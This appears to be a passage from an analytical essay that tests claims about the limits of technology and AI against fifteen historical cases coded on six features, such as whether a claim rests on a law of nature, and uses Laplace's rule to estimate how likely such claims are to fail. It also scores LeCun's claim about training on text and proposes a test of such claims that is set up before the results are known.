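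Those ratios may partly reflect a gap between companies, because the best model may not have been OpenAI's or Google's. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios were lower but still 33 and 41. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high for both companies. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than in either the scenario or the extrapolated trend.

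Naam attributes this to test designers preferring tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Real research tasks are messier because employees may give vague instructions, change their minds, or want work that fits in with a colleague's half-finished project.

He discusses the objection that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. If 15 percent were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach an 80 percent success rate overall. If more than 20 percent were impossible, it couldn't reach 80 percent at any task length. With impossible tasks in the set, the 12-minute figure would partly measure the quality of the requests. But if such tasks were equally common in June and October, they would not by themselves explain why the figure grew so slowly.

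Todd and Naam can both be right. Todd mostly checked forecasts of test scores and found that the forecasts were too low. Naam checked what people inferred from such scores about ordinary work, and those inferences were too optimistic. Someone who correctly predicted every benchmark result of 2026 could still have greatly overestimated how much research AI would do unaided.

Naam expects AI to progress very fast compared with most technologies. In September he had argued that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

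### How many of the misses were claims of impossibility

Almost none of the people who underestimated AI had called anything impossible. The forecasts of test scores, revenue and the Mathematical Olympiad were tied to dates, and the researchers' estimate was itself a date, 2054. Marcus rejected someone else's timetable, and Zitron made a prediction about business when he said companies would die. Zitron also suggested that AI had peaked, which implied a ceiling, but he was vague and phrased it as a question.

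Only one of the failed predictions used the word "ever". A mathematician on the LEAP panel was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math". This was a strong doubt about one kind of system, and it left open what other kinds of AI could do. The mathematician argued that language models reproduce patterns in language, and that such patterns can't supply the conceptual creativity advanced mathematics requires. The panel collected that answer in the summer of 2025, and the proofs of autumn 2026 contradicted it.

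## Which features separated limit claims that failed from those that held

The dated forecasts include too few claims of impossibility to help judge limit claims, but the historical cases, proofs and failed tests include many. Fifteen of those claims have a clear verdict, so they can be compared to see what the failed ones had in common.

### Fifteen claims and six features

The table codes each claim on six features, as things stood when people made it:

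- *Already passed*: something had already gone beyond the supposed limit.
- *Stretched model*: the bound came from using a formula or theorem outside the conditions where it is valid.
- *One design*: the argument covered only one kind of design, although people wanted the result by any means.
- *Unmeasured*: nobody had measurements from near the supposed limit.
- *Cost*: people read a rising cost, in money, power or effort, as an impossibility.
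- *Law*: the bound followed from a law of nature or a theorem, with few other assumptions.

An empty cell means no.

| Claim | Verdict | Already passed | Stretched model | One design | Unmeasured | Cost | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aircraft can fly faster than sound (1930s–40s) | Overturned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Aircraft cannot go much beyond 550 mph (1936) | Overturned | Yes | | Yes | | Yes | |
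| Jet engines will never be practical (1923) | Overturned | | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Light cannot print chip features below 1.44 micrometres (about 1978) | Overturned | | | Yes | | | |
| Practical codes cannot beat the ceiling set by 1960s decoders | Overturned | | | Yes | | Yes | |
| Networks with several trained layers are a dead end (1969) | Overturned | | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| A model trained on text cannot learn that an object moves with its table (2022) | Overturned | | | Yes | Yes | | |
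| Light microscopes cannot show details below about 200 nanometres (1873) | Bypassed | | | Yes | | | Yes |
| Scaling up transformers has an inherent weakness (2022) | Bypassed | | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Language models cannot produce long, correct answers (2023) | Bypassed | | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| No object with mass can reach the speed of light (1905) | Held | | | | | | Yes |
| No heat engine can beat Carnot's limit (1824) | Held | | | | Yes | | Yes |
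| No code can beat Shannon's limit (1948) | Held | | | | Yes | | Yes |
| No program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop (1936) | Held | | | | | | Yes |
| Conventional chips cannot keep raising their clock speed (2000s) | Held | | | Yes | | Yes | |

Counting the verdicts for each feature gives:

| Feature | Claims | Overturned | Bypassed | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already passed | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
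| Stretched model | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One design | 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Unmeasured | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Law | 5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All claims | 15 | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Whether a claim rested on a law or theorem best separates the claims that failed from those that held. Nobody has overturned any of the five that did, though scientists got around one of them, Abbe's limit on microscopes. Of the ten other claims, only the one about clock speeds has held, and it was about a particular kind of chip. The "one design" feature gives nearly the same split in reverse, so the two features should not count as separate evidence.

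A lack of measurements is a weaker sign that a limit claim will fail than the sound barrier suggests. It mattered a great deal in aviation, where one engineer quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Mach 1 Assaulting the Barrier* called the problem "a wind tunnel techniques barrier". But nobody had an engine anywhere near Carnot's limit in 1824 or a code near Shannon's in 1948. Both limits held because their proofs covered the untested region.

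If something has already passed a supposed limit, that should settle the question, but this was true of only two claims, both about aircraft. There are probably more such claims in AI, since Carlini writes that researchers have several times said language models could never do something that an existing model could already do.

### From counts to rough probabilities

With so few cases, the raw percentages are too extreme. Both claims about limits that something had already passed were wrong, but two cases can't justify certainty about a third. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple correction. If k of n cases turned out a certain way, the estimated probability that the next one will is

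(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula follows from assuming, before seeing any cases, that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary cases, one that failed and one that held, so two failures out of two become three out of four, or 75 percent.

The table applies the rule to claims with and without a law behind them. It counts both "overturned" and "bypassed" as failures. The last column shows the range that has a 95 percent probability of containing the true rate, under the same assumption.

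| Basis of the claim | Failed | Estimate for the next claim | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law or theorem | 1 of 5 | 2/7, or 29% | 4% to 64% |
| Neither | 9 of 10 | 10/12, or 83% | 59% to 98% |

Reclassifying one claim can move these figures by about ten percentage points. Abbe's limit counts as a law here because it follows from the wave nature of light. Someone could remove it from the group on the grounds that it also assumed the whole sample is visible at once. That would leave no failures among four claims, and an estimate of 1/6, or 17 percent. Someone else could add the claim about transformers because a theorem lies behind it. That would make two failures among six claims, and an estimate of 3/8, or 38 percent.

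The estimate for claims without a law is steadier. Moving the transformer claim out of that group changes it only from 83 to 82 percent. But the list is hand-picked, so both estimates may be too high.

### Clarke's two kinds of failure

The best-known explanation of why such claims fail comes from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962). Clarke had encountered the belief in a sound barrier himself. In September 1946, the test pilot Geoffrey de Havilland died when his experimental jet broke up in a high-speed dive. A few months later, in a card to Clarke (printed in the magazine VQR), the playwright George Bernard Shaw mistook the failure of this one aircraft for an "obvious limit to aeronautic speed" that applied to all aircraft.

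Clarke called the more common kind of mistake a failure of nerve, in which the expert has all the relevant facts but can't accept what they imply. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017) reprints his chapter on it. In one of his examples, Professor A. W. Bickerton argued in 1926 that nobody could shoot anything to the Moon. A projectile needs a speed of 7 miles per second to escape the Earth, which gives each gram 15,180 calories of energy. Nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500 calories per gram, so Bickerton concluded that it couldn't lift even itself.

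Bickerton's arithmetic was right, but the fuel does not have to leave the Earth. Ten grams of explosive contain enough energy for one gram of payload to escape, if almost none is wasted. Clarke added that nitroglycerine was a poor choice, because kerosene and liquid oxygen release much more energy for their weight. Fabius Maximus notes that Bickerton was discussing a giant gun rather than a rocket, but a gun's explosive charge also stays on Earth.

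In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell made a subtler mistake. He calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the correct figure at about one ton. In the table's terms, Campbell's calculation covered only one bad design, because he assumed a wasteful route and acceleration so weak that the rocket burned most of its fuel working against gravity.

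Clarke's other category is the failure of imagination, in which the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but lacks a vital one. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never learn what the stars are made of. According to Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke thought nobody could have foreseen the spectroscope, which identifies chemical elements from the light they give off or absorb. But the German optician Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark lines in sunlight about twenty years before Comte wrote. Those lines were evidence of the Sun's composition, though nobody knew that yet.

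Clarke also cites Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus but mocked people who expected to get useful energy from it. Rutherford was right about the reactions he knew, which took more energy to start than they released. But in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction in which each step would set off the next, five years before anyone discovered that uranium could sustain one. So the advances missed in some of what Clarke called failures of imagination were more foreseeable than he thought.

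Limit claims that failed for unforeseeable reasons seem to be rare. In *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for cases in which scientists wrongly called something impossible even though the evidence at the time supported them. He could offer only two rough examples, one of which was Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Sun was tens of millions of years old. The estimate was far too low because nobody yet knew about nuclear fusion.

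A reader suggested adding crystals one atom thick to the table. Physicists had calculated that these would be unstable, but in 2004 researchers in Manchester isolated graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. The calculation was correct for a flat crystal of unlimited size, but real sheets are small and usually rest on a support. Counting this case as another bypassed claim would raise the estimated failure rate of claims with a law behind them from 29 to 38 percent.

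Clarke's rule was that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. The chapters list many mistakes but don't count correct claims, so they can't show that the rule is usually true. Clarke even disputed the claim that nothing can travel faster than light, though nobody has found a way to do it. After Isaac Asimov made that claim in 1967, Clarke replied that Einstein's theory forbids only travel at exactly the speed of light, according to CooperToons' *Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov*.

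Clarke also claimed that anything theoretically possible will happen "if it is desired greatly enough". This is almost impossible to disprove, because any failure can be blamed on people not wanting it enough. In a 1999 foreword (excerpted in Arsov, 2025, *Quotes*), Clarke admitted that he had never imagined people would reach the Moon and then abandon it. He wrote that the timing of their return depended on politics and economics as much as on technology.

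### What a no-go theorem establishes

Most of Clarke's examples are mistaken judgements, but scientists have also drawn mistaken conclusions from correct proofs. Physicists call a result that rules something out a no-go theorem. *No-Go Theorems* (Lipton, 2013) gives the bans on perpetual motion and faster-than-light communication as examples.

*No-Go Theorems* (Dardashti 2021) describes a typical no-go theorem as involving a goal, some physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them and a wider framework, such as a particular theory. Some also rely on background facts. The theorem proves that these can't all be true together. It doesn't show which one is false, so a physicist who gives up the goal is making a choice the proof doesn't require.

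Dardashti's main example concerns symmetries, which are changes that leave the laws of physics the same. Some are changes in space or time, such as moving an experiment to another place. Others swap one kind of particle for another. In the 1960s, physicists hoped to combine both types of symmetry in a single structure, partly to explain why protons and neutrons have slightly different masses.

In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under five stated conditions, the symmetries of spacetime and the internal symmetries of particles could only exist side by side without affecting each other. Most physicists then gave up on combining them. Yet in the early 1970s three groups did so in what is now called supersymmetry. None was trying to get around the theorem, and their first papers did not mention it. They had used a more general kind of algebra, while Coleman and Mandula had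 assumed the standard kind without listing it among their conditions.

A faulty assumption can also survive for decades after someone has pointed it out. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no hidden facts about particles could complete quantum mechanics. Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, objected three years later that he had assumed what he set out to prove. Few physicists noticed her objection, and in 1963 two physicists still called the proof decisive. John Bell published a similar objection in 1966.

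Dardashti concludes that a new no-go theorem is best used at first to guide which assumptions to change. If every alternative leads to trouble, the case for impossibility becomes stronger. Dardashti's list of theorems that physicists got around is as selective as Clarke's list of mistakes, but the argument about their logic doesn't depend on how many there are. That argument also explains why the "law" column of the table works. Beating Carnot's limit with a heat engine would require giving up the second law of thermodynamics, whereas developers got around the limit on one-pass transformers just by letting the model write more text.

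Whether a limit matters also depends on what people want to do. Cuffaro argues that some no-go theorems in quantum physics are striking as statements about nature but don't constrain people who want to build machines that reproduce the same statistics. Turing's theorem likewise doesn't constrain everyday programming.

### Towers, balloons and language models

Carlini applies a similar test to language models by asking what would make a limit fundamental. He describes a common sceptical argument that compares these models to ever taller towers built to reach the Moon. Each tower gets closer, and a hot-air balloon goes much higher, but neither will ever arrive, so somebody has to invent the rocket.

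Carlini used to believe this about AI. He now objects that physical laws explain why towers and balloons can't reach the Moon. A balloon, for example, needs surrounding air to float, and the air runs out. He says nobody has found such a law for language models. People have instead proposed limits, and several have turned out to be wrong.

One proposed limit was that a model can't do better than the examples it learned from. But models trained on chess games between weak players played better than anyone in those games. One explanation is that weak players make different mistakes from one another, so a model that picks the most common move avoids many of them.

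Carlini then argues the other side, that anyone who claims they can build a machine that does everything better than people has to show that it is possible, and can't just demand proof that it isn't. Passing a few predicted limits doesn't rule out larger obstacles. He still expects something fundamental to stop the rapid improvement of language models, but admits that he has no evidence for it and no idea what it will be. He is also unsure who has the burden of proof, because when a trend has continued through a millionfold increase in scale, perhaps a person who says it won't survive another thousandfold increase should explain why.

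Confident claims that an advance will never happen, or that it will happen soon, both need evidence. If no known law rules out the advance, that is a good reason to doubt "never", as the table suggests. But it is poor evidence for "soon", because a technology can stop improving without reaching a fundamental limit. Clock speeds did, and Carlini gives the American space programme as another example. NASA's share of the federal budget rose from 0.1 percent in 1958 to about 4 percent seven years later, then fell by half within five years.

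The comparison with the Moon also leaves room for a sceptic such as LeCun, because rockets did get there.

### Scoring the claim about training on text

LeCun's November 2026 claim that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence is a good one to apply the table to, because it is unresolved and is about a specific method.

1. *Already passed?* No. No model trained only on text can yet do everything a person can do intellectually.
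2. *Stretched model?* No. LeCun doesn't calculate a limit from any formula.
3. *One design?* Yes. The claim covers models that learn only from text, while the goal is human-level intelligence by any means.
4. *Unmeasured?* Yes. Nobody knows what a far better model trained only on text could do.
5. *Cost?* No. LeCun doesn't argue that the training would be too expensive.
6. *Law?* No. The claim rests on an unproved premise about what text leaves out.

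The claim therefore belongs with the ten that had no law behind them. Nine of those failed, which gives the estimate of 10/12, or 83 percent. But two of the nine were only bypassed, and a bypass would leave LeCun right about text. Counting only the seven that were overturned outright lowers the estimate to 8/12, or 67 percent.

LeCun's own earlier claim about the object on a moving table is the only one in the table with exactly the same codes. One failure out of one gives 2/3, or 67 percent, which matches the other figure. The match means very little, because any single failed claim would give 67 percent, whatever it was about.

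The 67 percent figure can't be read as the chance that text alone will be enough for human-level AI, because knowing how an object moves with a table is a tiny part of human-level intelligence, and the features don't measure how much harder one task is than another. Developers who can train on images and video also have little reason to leave them out, so human-level AI could arrive without anyone learning whether text would have been enough.

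Majumdar's ceiling on reliability would fall in the other group because it follows from a theorem. According to the table, such claims have a 29 percent chance of failing.

### Weak points of the method

The features come from the same cases they are supposed to explain. The sound barrier has five of the six, partly because it suggested several of them. Henderson warned of the "seductive clarity" of technical explanations made after the event.

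Suppose a meaningless feature applied to five of the fifteen claims at random. The chance that at least four of those five would be among the five that held is 51 in 3,003, or 1.7 percent, so the result for "law" would be unlikely to arise by chance if only one feature had been tried. Someone who tried six such meaningless features would have about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one that did so well, and someone who tried thirty would have about a 40 percent chance. But there was good reason to expect "law" to matter before looking at the cases, because a law covers designs that nobody has built yet.

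The fifteen cases are also not independent. Both claims about aircraft speed rest on the same drag rise, and two of the claims about language models come from LeCun. If each pair counts once, seven of eight claims not based on a law failed. The estimate then drops only from 83 to 80 percent, but the range around it widens.

Leaving out open claims distorts the estimate more. A claim that AI will never do something can fail within a year, but without a proof, it takes decades of failed attempts to show that it has held. It is therefore unsurprising that all four AI claims in the table failed. The open claims include LeCun's claim about text, the one about learning human-like intelligence, and the one about reaching AGI by scaling up current approaches. If these three eventually hold, the failures will be 9 out of 13 and the estimate will fall to 67 percent.

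Some of the codes are debatable too. Carnot's limit covers every heat engine but not fuel cells, so one could call heat engines a single design. It is doubtful how much the public belief in a sound barrier depended on the formula that gives infinity at Mach 1, since the phrase came from a graph of measured drag.

The largest difference between aviation and AI is that the aviation claims were about a single speed, Mach 1, and instruments could show after one flight that an aircraft had passed it. Carlini points out that "human level" can't be measured on one scale, because a machine may be far better than people at chess and useless at something else. Nobody has found anything in AI like the peak in the drag coefficient near Mach 1, so there is no reason to assume that progress will get easier after some particular point.

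### A test that starts before the results

A better test would collect the claims before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers could take every claim that AI cannot do something from a fixed set of 2027 sources, such as all the papers at two large conferences and all the interviews in five newspapers. They would decide in advance what would count as passing each limit, and report how many claims were too vague to use.

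Two people would then code the six features independently. If they often disagreed, the features would need better definitions before the test continued. The researchers would also publish a probability that each claim will fail by a certain date. They could score these forecasts with the squared error, known as the Brier score. A forecast of 83 percent scores 0.03 if the claim fails and 0.69 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, so the features would be useful only if forecasts based on them had a lower average score. Those forecasts should also beat giving every claim the same probability, based on how often earlier claims failed.

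The number of claims needed to test a feature depends on how well it separates claims that failed from those that held. If 80 percent of claims not based on a law fail, compared with 30 percent of those that are, about 15 claims in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the true rates are 80 and 60 percent, it would take about 80 in each group.

Researchers could include open claims by adding up the years of serious attempts on each one. If people spent five years trying to pass each of ten limits and passed two, two claims would have failed in about 50 claim-years, or roughly 4 percent a year. Untested claims would add nothing to the total years.

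Carlini has proposed a smaller version for a single sceptic. The sceptic would write a set of problems that people find trivial but that no model should be able to solve in the near future. The two would publish it together and wait a year or two. In March 2025 Carlini gave the models a 70 percent chance of winning.
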